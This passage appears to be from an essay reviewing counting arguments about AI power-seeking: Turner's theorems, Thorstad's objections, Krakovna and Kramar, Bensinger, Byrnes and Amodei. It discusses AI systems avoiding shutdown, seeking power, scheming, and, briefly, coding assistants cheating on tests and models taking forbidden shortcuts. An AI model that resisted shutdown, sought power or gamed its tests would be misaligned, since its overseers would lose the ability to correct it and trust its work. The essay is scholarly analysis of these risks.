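| The whole series of pictures | All but about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹, at most |
| The pictures and the agent's own actions | No majority either way |

The environment is the same in every row. In the last row, each first move leads to the same number of possible histories, so neither has an advantage. Gallow's results changed in much the same way when he included the agent's act in the description of a world. Turner took the last row to show that instrumental convergence needs some assumption about the structure of goals. That seems right, and it means the majority doesn't come from the environment alone.

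### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that the tendency doesn't depend on optimal behaviour. A decision procedure has settings, such as a utility function, the rewards in a training run or just a number. It is retargetable from A to B if, whenever its settings lead it to A, some rearrangement of them would lead it to B. If there are *n* such rearrangements, and they all produce different settings, then in every orbit

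$$(\text{settings that lead to B})\;\ge\; n\times(\text{settings that lead to A})$$

This is also a stronger result than the first paper's, which guaranteed only that at least as many reward functions would favor the larger set of options as the smaller one. In the new paper's version of the three-outcome case, Pac-Man can die at once or survive to eat a cherry or an apple. Turner and Tadepalli write that their table of the six possible utility functions "suggests a counting argument", so they used the term well before Belrose and Pope criticized such arguments.

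One of their examples is a procedure with a setting from 1 to 6 that chooses A at 1 and B at every other number. Five of the six settings lead to B, but someone who wants A and knows how the procedure works will set it to 1 regardless of that count.

Their longer example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. Many more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most ways of rewarding the screen at step 1,000 favour leaving the room. But a training method is retargetable in this sense only if it is good enough to find the way out. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm for Atari games, can't find it, so changing its rewards can't make it leave. A method that could explore the next three rooms would leave to get a sword if swords earned more than keys, and stay for the key in the first room if keys earned more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate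 that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and that power-seeking will therefore appear once methods are good enough.

Two ways of counting can also give opposite results for this game. Suppose four of the player's five possible first actions would be fatal. If the settings attach rewards to actions, four-fifths of each orbit favours a fatal action. If they attach rewards to final outcomes, most of the orbit favours the one safe action, because it leads to many more outcomes. Both counts are correct, and the relevant one depends on how a real training method responds when people change its settings.

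Turner proposed testing this by training agents with many different rewards in simulated environments. If changing the rewards didn't easily redirect the agents, retargetability wouldn't explain any power-seeking they showed. These experiments would be useful, but they wouldn't show which settings developers will choose.

### Turner's change of mind

In May 2023, Turner added a note to the post that contains the pixel example, calling the post "beautiful" and correct in its narrow technical claims, but "practically irrelevant to alignment". In his 2024 memo, he dismissed both papers as "irrelevant counting arguments" and said he had misdirected thousands of hours to proving theorems about power-seeking.

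His main reason was that a reward is not a goal. In the theorems, the agent does whatever earns the most reward. In modern training, the reward is a number that controls how strongly each update reinforces what the model has just done, and the network needn't have reward as its goal or even represent it. For example, the CoinRun players received rewards only for reaching the coin, but they learned to run to the right. So even if avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions, networks trained on them won't necessarily avoid it.

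The AI researcher Richard Ngo had made a similar objection in an earlier exchange with Turner. Ngo thought it was misguided to study optimal policies at all. If our neurons were arranged in the best possible way for leaving descendants, we would probably be born knowing a vast amount, but this doesn't help predict what people actually do. He also argued that the goals an agent might learn are very different from the reward functions people might train it on. Networks might easily learn to follow rules but rarely learn to plan for distant results, in which case agents could do well on almost any reward function without developing a general desire for power.

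Turner replied that it helps to start with a simple model, such as a spherical cow rolling downhill, and then add the details that matter. Ngo answered that Turner's model was more like a cow of infinite weight, which would swallow the bottom of the hill. He thought that some simplifications leave people understanding less than before, and that Turner hadn't shown that his was useful. Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that he had made a serious error by not listening.

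Turner still thinks the theorems are correct and interesting. In the same note, he suggested that they apply to the goals an agent represents internally and plans with, rather than to optimal policies for a reward function. He had also said that the 2022 paper, unlike the first, had a chance of applying to realistic agents. His 2024 memo is harsher, but there he was criticizing the idea that ordinary language-model training would produce schemers by accident. He excluded systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously, and said he worries about people giving AI agents large-scale projects.

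Turner's point about reward is a strong objection to using the 2021 paper to make predictions about trained networks, but it is different from the objection to counting. Someone could accept his point and count the goals that networks might learn instead of the rewards that people might choose. They would still need a reason to treat those goals as equally likely.

### Splitting shutdown into many states

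In his 2026 paper, Thorstad first objects that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, while the case for catastrophe requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent might keep its options open to save whales, for example. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anybody.

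Thorstad then gives a case in which the same count favours the harmless choice. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent does nothing more dangerous than count sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that at least as many reward functions favour going to Dreamland as favour either alternative.

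We can see the reversal in the case with three end states. Suppose the agent can settle in any of *m* states in Dreamland, or stay outside and settle in A or B. Each end state is best equally often, so

$$\text{share of the orbit for which Dreamland is best}=\frac{m}{m+2}$$

With one state, which is ordinary shutdown, the share is a third. It rises to a half with two states and to 98 per cent with 98.

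Defenders of the theorems could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland. The danger would then be easy to avoid, because engineers could offer Dreamland to every AI. Defenders could instead say that an intelligent agent would realise that the dream states are all much the same, and value them about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this second answer, but points out that it gives up on counting states. If the agent treats a thousand dream states much like one shutdown state, we can't infer much about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

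The indifference problem arises here too. Giving every member of an orbit equal weight means treating each end state as equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The probability that shutdown is best then depends on how many states we divide shutdown into, just as the probability that Bertrand's chord is long depends on which quantity we spread probability over.

It isn't obvious that shutdown should be modelled as a single state. The world goes on after an AI is switched off, and an AI that cares about the world would care what happens next. In the 2021 paper's version of Pac-Man, the "game over" state shows the final position, so dying now and dying later count as different end states. Many of the thousands of end states counted in favour of staying alive are presumably later deaths.

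A defender could reply that an agent can bring about more varied results if it stays on, and that most goals are about such results rather than about which sheep to count. This is plausible, but it replaces the count with a claim about what goals are like. It resembles Gillen's proposal that an agent should find similar worlds similarly attractive. Tarsney's argument that survival adds options without removing any also avoids the problem, because it doesn't depend on how many states we include in the model.

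### Values an agent might have had

Thorstad's other objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the agent. An AI that prefers shutdown acts on that preference, even if most rearrangements of its values would favour staying on. The rearrangements would matter if the AI could easily have ended up with one of them, so that its preference for shutdown was a matter of luck. We can't use Turner's 2021 model to find out whether it could have, because the model includes no training process.

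Thorstad's example about the old lady illustrates the same point. When his only options are to help her or rob her, half of the arrangements of his values favour a crime. When he can also blackmail or murder her, 18 of the 24 arrangements do, although his character and upbringing haven't changed.

The objection to the count is convincing. But Thorstad also expects that a superintelligent AI with imperfect training could still reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That claim about what training will produce needs evidence just as much as the claim that an AI's values could easily have been rearranged.

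### Theorems without a probability distribution

One reply to the indifference objection is that the theorems don't assert any probability distribution. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, made this point in an online discussion. The theorems typically state that for every reward function of one kind there are *N* others of another kind. Anyone who reads this as a probability has to add a uniform distribution. The reply defends the mathematics, but not the predictions about AI that people base on it.

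Shah at first thought that a more realistic distribution would lead to much the same conclusion. Suppose that simple reward functions are more likely, and that each extra bit of description halves the probability. We can describe a power-seeking variant of a reward function by describing the original and adding an instruction to rearrange it, which should make it only slightly more complex. Another participant pointed out that the instruction must also specify which of the *N* variants we mean, and this takes log₂ *N* bits. If the original takes *K* bits and the rest of the instruction takes *c* bits, the total weight of the *N* variants is

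$$N\times 2^{-(K+c+\log_2 N)}=2^{-(K+c)}$$

The *N* cancels out, so the *N* variants together have less weight than the single reward function they came from. The participant added that *c* could easily be more than 100 bits, because the instruction has to include a description of the environment. Shah withdrew the claim, though Turner thought the argument still pointed to something useful.

Some variants may have shorter descriptions, so the calculation gives only a minimum and doesn't show that power-seeking goals are unlikely. But it does show that an enormous majority of goals by number may not hold most of the probability once some goals are more likely than others.

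### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training when counting reward functions. They accept that an AI may not learn to pursue its training reward, and that training doesn't pick from all possible goals. They assume that the AI learns some goal from the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the AI's behaviour in training was optimal. For an AI trained to play CoinRun, the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.

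The trained agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. The researchers assume that during training it never visited any of the states it can reach from there. Its training behaviour therefore doesn't restrict the rewards its goal assigns to those states, and we can swap those rewards without leaving the set.

In their model, shutdown earns its reward once, while the agent can return to some other states again and again. Let V be the number of visits to such a state, with later visits discounted. If γ is 0.9 and the agent can go straight to the state and stay there,

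$$V=1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots=10$$

Suppose shutdown is worth 8 and each of 10 visits to the other state is worth 0.5. Shutting down is better, because the visits are worth only 5 in total. If we swap the two rewards, the visits are worth 80 in total and shutdown is worth 0.5. If V is greater than 1 for *n* states, there are *n* such swaps, so at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown.

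Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the set. They list this among the simplifying assumptions they would like future work to examine. They also assume that rewards are never negative. This matters because if every state gave a negative reward, an agent that shut down would receive that reward once instead of repeatedly.

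Their approach answers Turner's complaint about confusing rewards with goals, and partly answers the complaint that nobody draws goals from the whole space of possibilities. But the objection to counting still applies, and the approach is more exposed to the overfitting parody than the original theorems were. This is because it draws evenly from the goals that fit the training behaviour, much as the parody draws evenly from the functions that fit the training data.

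In both cases, an even draw means that nothing learned in training carries over to new situations. An AI that had accepted shutdown a thousand times in one office would then be no more likely to accept it in another office where every state it could reach was new to it. Real networks do carry over what they learn, as the addition network and the CoinRun players did.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, similarly says that Krakovna and Kramar's result replaces one idealisation, optimality, with another, training-compatibility. It also describes power-seeking as "proven or measured" wherever proof and measurement are currently possible. These proofs establish power-seeking for most of the goals in a set, but we still don't know whether training would select one of those goals.

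Krakovna and Kramar do show that good behaviour in training can't by itself rule out an AI that avoids shutdown in a new situation. To estimate how likely such an AI is, researchers would have to replace the uniform draw with evidence about how learned goals carry over. That evidence could point either way, since an AI that had learned to accept shutdown might go on accepting it, while one that had learned to finish its tasks might avoid shutdown because being shut down would interrupt them. We could predict that avoidance from the AI's goal without counting any others.

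## Counting plans, and whether an AI must have goals

Even Krakovna and Kramar's model needs an assumption about which goal training produces. Some defenders think we can leave goals out of the argument, and argue that most plans for achieving something very hard are dangerous, whoever carries them out. If so, an AI that succeeds at a hard enough task will probably do great harm, whatever its goals are.

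### A random plan that succeeds

Rob Bensinger gave a detailed version of this argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Bensinger's example of a hard task is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, a way to run a working copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed.

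1. Take all the plans that anyone could write down in a formal language, weight them by length, and pick one at random.
2. Suppose we know only that this plan would succeed in producing fast whole-brain emulation.
3. The plan will usually include gaining knowledge, technology and resources and removing possible threats, because these steps make success more likely.
4. People are possible threats, and our bodies, food and air are resources.
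5. So carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

Bensinger allows that some successful plans are safe, but says the vast majority aren't. He concludes that the danger is "in the task itself" and doesn't come from anything murky about agents or self-awareness.

Bensinger counts plans instead of goals and weights them by length, presumably so that shorter plans count for more. Most claims about "most goals" come with no such measure. A critic therefore can't object that "most" is meaningless, but can still question whether a random draw of plans is relevant to AI.

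Bensinger answers with a separate premise, that machine learning is on track to produce things that resemble randomly sampled plans more than the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses. He says engineers are building powerful search processes, not people made of silicon. He doesn't think training on human writing changes this, because a system can model people without being like them, just as a weather model doesn't have to be like the weather.

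The conclusion about AI depends on this premise, which is a claim about what training produces. One LessWrong reader of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* disliked the language of random sampling, because training favours simple solutions over others that fit equally well, but wasn't sure how much this mattered to Bensinger's argument. Bensinger says that safety requires machinery that draws from "a much narrower space of plans". If such machinery is possible, the danger depends on the machinery as well as the task.

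A made-up example shows how the two interact. Suppose 1,000 plans would succeed, and 990 of them are dangerous. If an AI is *k* times as likely to choose any particular safe plan as any particular dangerous one, then

$$P(\text{dangerous plan})=\frac{990}{990+10k}$$

With no preference for safe plans (*k* = 1), the probability is 99 per cent. It falls to about 50 per cent if *k* is 100 and to 9 per cent if *k* is 1,000. But if there were a trillion dangerous plans for every safe one, even a preference of 1,000 to one would make almost no difference. We need to know both the ratio of dangerous to safe plans and the strength of the preference for safe ones, and nobody has measured either.

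Gyges regards any count of the ways things could go wrong as a counting argument, even if it doesn't mention the space of possible minds. One of Gyges's examples is a sentence from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about a superintelligence that could make anything it liked: "We would not be its favorite things, among all things it could create." This follows easily if the AI's tastes have nothing to do with us, since we would then be one candidate among a vast number, but it doesn't follow if training on human writing gives the AI tastes that are partly about people. Gyges also finds it odd that defenders believe capable minds have the pursuit of power in common but don't look for other common features that might help people avoid bad outcomes.

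### What the environment settles and what it leaves open

Turner criticised the argument from plans in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, published in January 2026. He was responding to Bensinger and to Zack M. Davis, who had said in a group discussion that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and not about AI psychology. Turner uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI works out what to do next, including its goals, rules of thumb and search methods. He doesn't argue that advanced AI is safe.

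Bensinger claims that most *plans* that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Turner calls this success-conditioned convergence and distinguishes it from instrumental convergence, the claim that most *goals* favour similar actions. He thinks both claims depend on how the AI makes decisions.

He imagines standing in a long hallway with a few minutes to spare. A one-way door at one end leads to a room full of apples, and a one-way door at the other leads to bananas. The building makes it impossible for him to eat both fruits in that time, however he thinks about it. But it doesn't determine whether he goes for the apples, the bananas or neither and stays where he is.

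An AI likewise needs some rule for choosing among the plans available to it. According to Turner, people who say that the danger is in the task are assuming a particular rule:

$$f_{\text{pure-success}}(\text{Plans})=\underset{p\,\in\,\text{Plans}}{\arg\max}\ \text{SuccessProbability}(p)$$

The AI picks whichever plan is most likely to succeed and considers nothing else. A different AI might apply the same rule only to safe plans. It would succeed less often, and Turner calls the difference the alignment tax. If the best plan overall has a 95 per cent chance of success and the best safe plan has an 80 per cent chance, the tax is 15 percentage points. Although the environment determines the size of the tax, AIs can differ in whether they accept the lower chance of success.

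The danger is in the task if no safe plan could accomplish it, as in Turner's example of torturing everyone forever. If safe plans work as well as any others, all the danger comes from the AI. Most tasks are somewhere in between. In the office-work experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, for instance, two models with the same task and the same opportunity to cheat made different choices.

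Under the pure-success rule, the number of dangerous plans doesn't matter. The AI will choose the plan most likely to work, even if it is the only safe plan out of 1,000 or the only dangerous one. The number matters only if the AI chooses more or less at random from the plans that would succeed. So a defender can argue either that AIs will choose plans roughly at random, which nobody has shown, or that they will care only about success. The second claim is about an AI's motives, so it needs evidence about motives.

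Turner's theorems need assumptions of this kind too. The version of the essay on his website, TurnTrout, mentions agents that always act optimally, agents that settle for anything good enough, and perhaps more realistic kinds of decision-maker. He thinks his opponents could reasonably make the weaker claim that training an AI very hard for success may, by default, produce one that chooses dangerous plans, largely because such plans are so common. He adds in a footnote that companies might deploy AIs that care only about success because these are more profitable, but that this is an argument about economic competition.

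### The gas in two containers

A commenter replied that Turner had shown only that the choice of plan matters in principle. The commenter compared the problem to two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. Nobody who closes the door will trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on the left, and the basic reason is that hardly any arrangements of the particles have that many there. A device that tracked every particle and opened and shut the door at the right moments could do it, but that possibility doesn't invalidate the explanation. In the same way, the commenter argued, "most programs that lead to a mind-uploading device also kill humanity" could be a good first explanation of why a real project would end badly.

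If 10,000 gas particles are each equally likely to be on either side, the chance of finding more than 55 per cent on the left is less than 1 in 10²³, and a real container holds far more particles. We trust this count because we know that the particles mix thoroughly and that someone who closes a door in the ordinary way ignores where the particles are. Training is more like the tracking device, since every update depends on what the network does, but updates can respond only to behaviour that occurs during training.

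The commenter argued only that Turner hadn't shown AI to be unlike the gas, not that it is like the gas. This is fair, because the possibility that an AI will choose safe plans doesn't make it likely. Turner maintained that it is still wrong to blame the space of programs rather than the way people generate programs from it. By the end, the commenter agreed that if a program killed us, the problem would be how people generated it, but thought it could also be fair to blame the space, assuming an even spread of probability.

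Another commenter thought Turner was talking about the probabilities of different behaviours, not about how an AI makes decisions. A rule that never chooses an unsafe plan gives those plans a probability of zero, but we can't infer from this what calculations happen inside the AI. That seems right, but it doesn't help Bensinger, whose argument depends on those probabilities either way.

### From useful work to a dangerous agent

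A related criticism concerns *The Problem*, in which MIRI argues that building superintelligence with current methods would probably lead to human extinction. The August 2025 LessWrong post *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* argues that MIRI's document replaces a specific premise with a vaguer one and then draws a conclusion from the vaguer one.

The post begins with a joke about guessing how many children a stranger has. The number is a nonnegative 32-bit integer, a kind of whole number that computers use, and more than 99.9 per cent of those are greater than a million, so the stranger probably has more than a million children. This reasoning ignores what we know about how many children people have.

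The author thinks MIRI makes the same mistake about AIs that do useful work. The post gives the following version of MIRI's argument, which the author admits is a caricature.

1. An AI builds football stadiums on its own.
2. To do so, it must show many kinds of goal-directed behaviour.
3. Goal-directed systems often try to eliminate agents that threaten them.
4. So the stadium builder will probably try to eliminate agents that threaten it.

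A stadium builder does have to deal with unreliable suppliers, negotiate with planners and decide how to spend a limited budget, but we can imagine it doing all this without needing to eliminate anybody. The fourth step seems plausible only if we think about goal-directed agents in general instead of stadium builders.

The author suggests two assumptions that could rescue the conclusion. The first is that the AI has to work while under attack, though an AI that fends off hackers needn't resist its legitimate owners. The second is that an AI with some features of a goal-directed agent will develop the rest as it becomes more capable. The author doubts this, partly from experience with programming assistants, which worked hard to make their code pass its tests and sometimes cheated, but never tried to talk the author into an easier specification or into requesting unneeded code. This is one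 user's experience with 2025 models, so it is weak evidence about more capable ones.

One reply used a short calculation. Let X mean that an AI carries out long projects, Y that it acts in a goal-directed way, and A that it is dangerous, and suppose that everything in X is also in Y. Then

$$P(X\mid Y)\le\frac{P(\text{not }A\mid Y)}{P(\text{not }A\mid X)}$$

This holds because every safe AI that carries out long projects is also a safe goal-directed AI. If 99 per cent of goal-directed AIs are dangerous but half of those that carry out long projects are safe, then AIs that carry out long projects make up at most 2 per cent of goal-directed AIs. The commenter gave the example of reporting a tiger in your garden as "a feline". The description misleads animal-control officers only because so few of the felines they deal with are tigers. But systems that carry out long projects are the standard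 example of goal-directed agents, so the commenter thought that describing them as goal-directed loses little relevant information.

The inequality is correct but doesn't establish the conclusion, because we need to know which population the 99 per cent describes. The author replied that stadium builders come from a list of things people want AIs to do, while dangerous agents come from a thought experiment about goals, and that something common in one may be rare in the other. If we use a single population, such as all the AIs that companies will build, AIs that do long projects may well be a large part of it. But in that case we can't know that almost all goal-directed AIs are dangerous without already knowing that most AIs that do long projects are dangerous.

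Other readers thought that stadiums were too easy an example. They argued that people already know how to build stadiums, so engineers could divide the work among well-tested AIs or train one in a simulation. Nobody could do either for eliminating all diseases, and an AI working on that might have to create other AIs that people don't understand. The author answered that curing diseases would still consist mostly of very good but recognisable science, negotiation and project management. The author agreed, however, that a task such as liberating North Korea would be riskier. This exchange makes Bensinger's argument look more plausible for some tasks than for others, as we should expect if the alignment tax varies from task to task.

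One critic of the post said the mistake in the joke about children was spreading probability evenly over the integers. Another reader pointed out that 32-bit integers in real programs are usually small, so even someone who had forgotten about the children should have guessed a much lower number. They have a point, since the joke both drops a premise and applies the principle of indifference without justification. But correcting the distribution alone still gives a poor estimate of how many children someone has.

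### Goals as causes and goals as summaries

All these arguments describe an AI as pursuing something. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope question what that means. Under goal realism, an AI's goal is a real part of its inner workings that explains its behaviour. In one version, the goal sits in a "goal slot" separate from the machinery that achieves it, so the same machinery would pursue a new goal put in the slot. Under goal reductionism, which Belrose and Pope prefer, an AI learns a large collection of habits that different situations set off, and to say it has a goal is to summarise a pattern in its behaviour.

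The distinction matters for counting because we can imagine filling a goal slot at random. Under Huemer's restricted version of the principle of indifference, a goal slot could also justify applying the principle to goals but not to behaviour. If a goal is only a summary of behaviour, a random draw of goals makes little sense. We would have to count possible behaviours instead, and the overfitting parody shows that this can lead to badly wrong conclusions.

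Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce a goal slot, a separate part of the system that could hold any goal. They quote Beren Millidge, who points out that a system able to pursue any goal must keep information that is useless for its present one and can't take shortcuts that suit that goal. Specialising is usually more efficient. One commenter replied that evolution, like training, shaped whole systems at once and still produced separate organs. That is a good reason not to rule out separate parts, but it doesn't show that one of them will be a goal slot.

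Their more interesting argument is that an explicit objective inside an AI might not be the AI's goal. They imagine a hospital system that plans operations. A language model generates N plans, a classifier estimates how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. The classifier makes no difference if N is 1, and even if N is 100, it can only select from the plans the language model generates. The system's behaviour therefore depends on both parts, and "minimise lawsuits" may describe it badly.

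Belrose and Pope think that as N grows, the system would find plans that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It wouldn't pursue its objective more ruthlessly, for example by suggesting that staff blackmail the hospital's administrator. The classifier learned from old records in which ordinary features such as cleaning and checking distinguished safe plans from risky ones, so a plan full of those features would score higher than one that mentions blackmail.

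This is a convincing example of a powerful search that doesn't lead to scheming, but it depends on the classifier's limits. If the language model suggested blackmail and the system could accurately predict each plan's effects, it might find that blackmail would prevent lawsuits. The example also gives little reassurance about unintended behaviour, since a hospital that never operates would be a disaster for its patients.

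Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all the dots are flies, both aims lead to the same meals. Fodor took this as a reason to doubt the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he went wrong by assuming that the frog must have one precise inner aim. They say evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, which is easier than giving them a precise aim, and that the same is true of training an AI.

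But the worry about AI largely concerns situations unlike those in training. The CoinRun players' behaviour surprised the researchers as soon as the coin moved, so the problem remains even if we don't attribute inner goals to the players. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is still an open question which of an AI's learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

### What reductionism would change

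In a footnote, Belrose and Pope say that an agent's goal can't change unless its behavior would change in at least one possible situation. This makes reductionism more plausible, but it also means reductionism doesn't rule out schemers. A schemer and an honest AI may behave identically in every test and still differ in what they would do if nobody could stop them, and a reductionist can describe that difference as easily as a realist can.

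The older theses mostly hold up in a similar way. The existence reading of orthogonality becomes the claim that a highly capable system could reliably steer the world towards more or less any outcome. Armstrong's construction, in which a simple agent asks an oracle what each action would lead to, still supports this claim because it describes what the whole system would do. The equal-likelihood reading, already weak, holds up much less well. Without a separate goal to draw at random, it depends on the assumption that behaviour in new situations is random too.

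For instrumental convergence, the premise that an AI wants something becomes the premise that it brings that thing about in many different circumstances, including new ones. An AI can do this to a greater or lesser degree. One that has only a collection of habits might finish its usual tasks without ever interfering with its off switch. In the office-work experiment, models took forbidden shortcuts more often when these would help, which suggests that they were doing more than repeating fixed habits, whether or not they contain goals.

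Reductionism therefore rules out one way of getting from a count to a probability, but leaves the argument from a known goal largely intact. Some defenders also don't rely on a goal slot. Soares explains in *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* that he doesn't mean any practical AI will necessarily be neatly organised around a single objective. Byrnes's arithmetic about "The goal is" does seem to need something like a slot, so reductionism is a more serious problem for that argument.

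### Whether hard tasks require planning

If goals are a matter of degree, we can ask what would push an AI towards the more dangerous end of the scale. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists the usual reasons to expect goal-directed AI. Such systems would be economically valuable, training may produce them even when nobody intends it, and some theorists argue that rational behaviour has to be coherent. The first two reasons are claims about what companies and training will produce, so they don't require counting goals.

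In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes gives a more detailed argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI). Random actions would almost never run an innovative company for years or invent a new science, so something must explain how an AI that could do these things finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

Byrnes gives two explanations for how an AI can be capable. One is consequentialism, by which he means that the AI wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that bring them about. He thinks such systems are ruthless unless somebody finds a way to prevent it. A system given the rule that lying is bad may learn only that getting caught is bad. The other explanation is imitation, to which Byrnes credits almost all of language models' abilities. The models copy people, and since most people aren't ruthless,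 the models aren't either. But he doesn't think imitation can take an AI far beyond what people already know.

To illustrate this limit, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People who started with Stone Age knowledge eventually invented writing, science and industry. To do something comparable, the models would need a way to choose which of their new ideas to keep. He thinks that choice would have to depend on results, and that over the centuries this process would gradually replace whatever the models had learned from people.

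A commenter objected that human inventors also judge ideas by their results, and most of them aren't ruthless. The commenter argued that a model that imitated people well enough would imitate how they learn and invent as well as what they already know. Byrnes replied that models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between, at least not in a way that would carry over to a completely new subject. The commenter also pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training.

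Byrnes starts from success at a hard task and asks what could explain it, without relying on the principle of indifference. This is closer to how Belrose thinks we should reason. Byrnes also says something about how an AI would choose its plans, which is an advantage over Bensinger's argument. The weak point is the step from planning to ruthlessness. Humans plan for the future and still care about each other, and Byrnes attributes that care to evolved social instincts. He doesn't think anyone knows how to give an AI an equivalent, so his conclusion depends on how well people can shape what a planning AI cares about.

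### Amodei's objection to a single goal

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects both the idea that AI could never turn against people and the idea that it inevitably will. In the usual pessimistic argument, as he describes it, a model trained on many different tasks learns to seek power in general, because gaining power helps with all of them, and it carries this habit into the real world.

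Amodei thinks this treats a vague argument about incentives as a proof. He objects to the hidden assumption that a model will focus obsessively on "a single, coherent, narrow goal" and work out for itself how to achieve it. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more complicated. According to Amodei, a model picks up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", from the writing it learns to predict. Later training seems mostly to select among these instead of giving the model a new goal. It can also teach the model how to do its tasks, so the model doesn't have to work that out alone.

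Amodei still takes the danger seriously. He says that models develop many strange behaviours, some of which will be persistent and coherent, and some destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious AIs in science fiction, conclude that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or decide that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. It might even seek power because it has taken on the personality of an evil mastermind, rather than as a means to something else. Like Carlsmith's hazy argument, this one infers a risk worth worrying about from the many ways things could go wrong. Amodei has the advantage of being able to cite odd behaviour that researchers have already seen in tests, but he gives no way to estimate what fraction of it would become catastrophic.

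A commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology* replied that the single goal is "a carefully argued conclusion" and not a hidden assumption. An AI may value several things and still behave as if it valued only one. Suppose it values parks and statues, each unit of either costs one unit of material, and its total satisfaction with *p* parks and *s* statues is

$$U=(1-e^{-p})+\left(1-\frac{1}{1+s}\right)$$

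Neither part can exceed 1, but the benefit of extra parks shrinks much faster. With 10 units of material, the AI does best with about 4 units of parks and 6 of statues. With a million units, it does best with about 28 units of parks and the rest in statues. An AI that seemed balanced when it had few resources now looks obsessed with statues, although its values haven't changed.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that having several goals is enough to make an AI safe. It doesn't fully answer Amodei, because he doubts its assumption that the AI uses a fixed rule to add up how well each goal is met and uses every available resource to increase the total.

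A LessWrong reader criticised Amodei on other grounds, arguing that an AI that doesn't seek power in some form won't be powerful enough for what people want from it. Even if it were, the reader added, someone else could build a more powerful system that does seek power, probably with less effort. Another reader defended Amodei with the example of a programming agent that understands that taking over the world might help it finish some software, but writes the code anyway because training has shaped it to write code and not to maximise the probability that the software exists. The defender accepted that a power-seeking system might be more powerful, but said that people's incentives to build one recklessly belong to a different argument. That seems right, because those incentives are a reason to worry about competition between developers, where the danger comes from what people choose to build.
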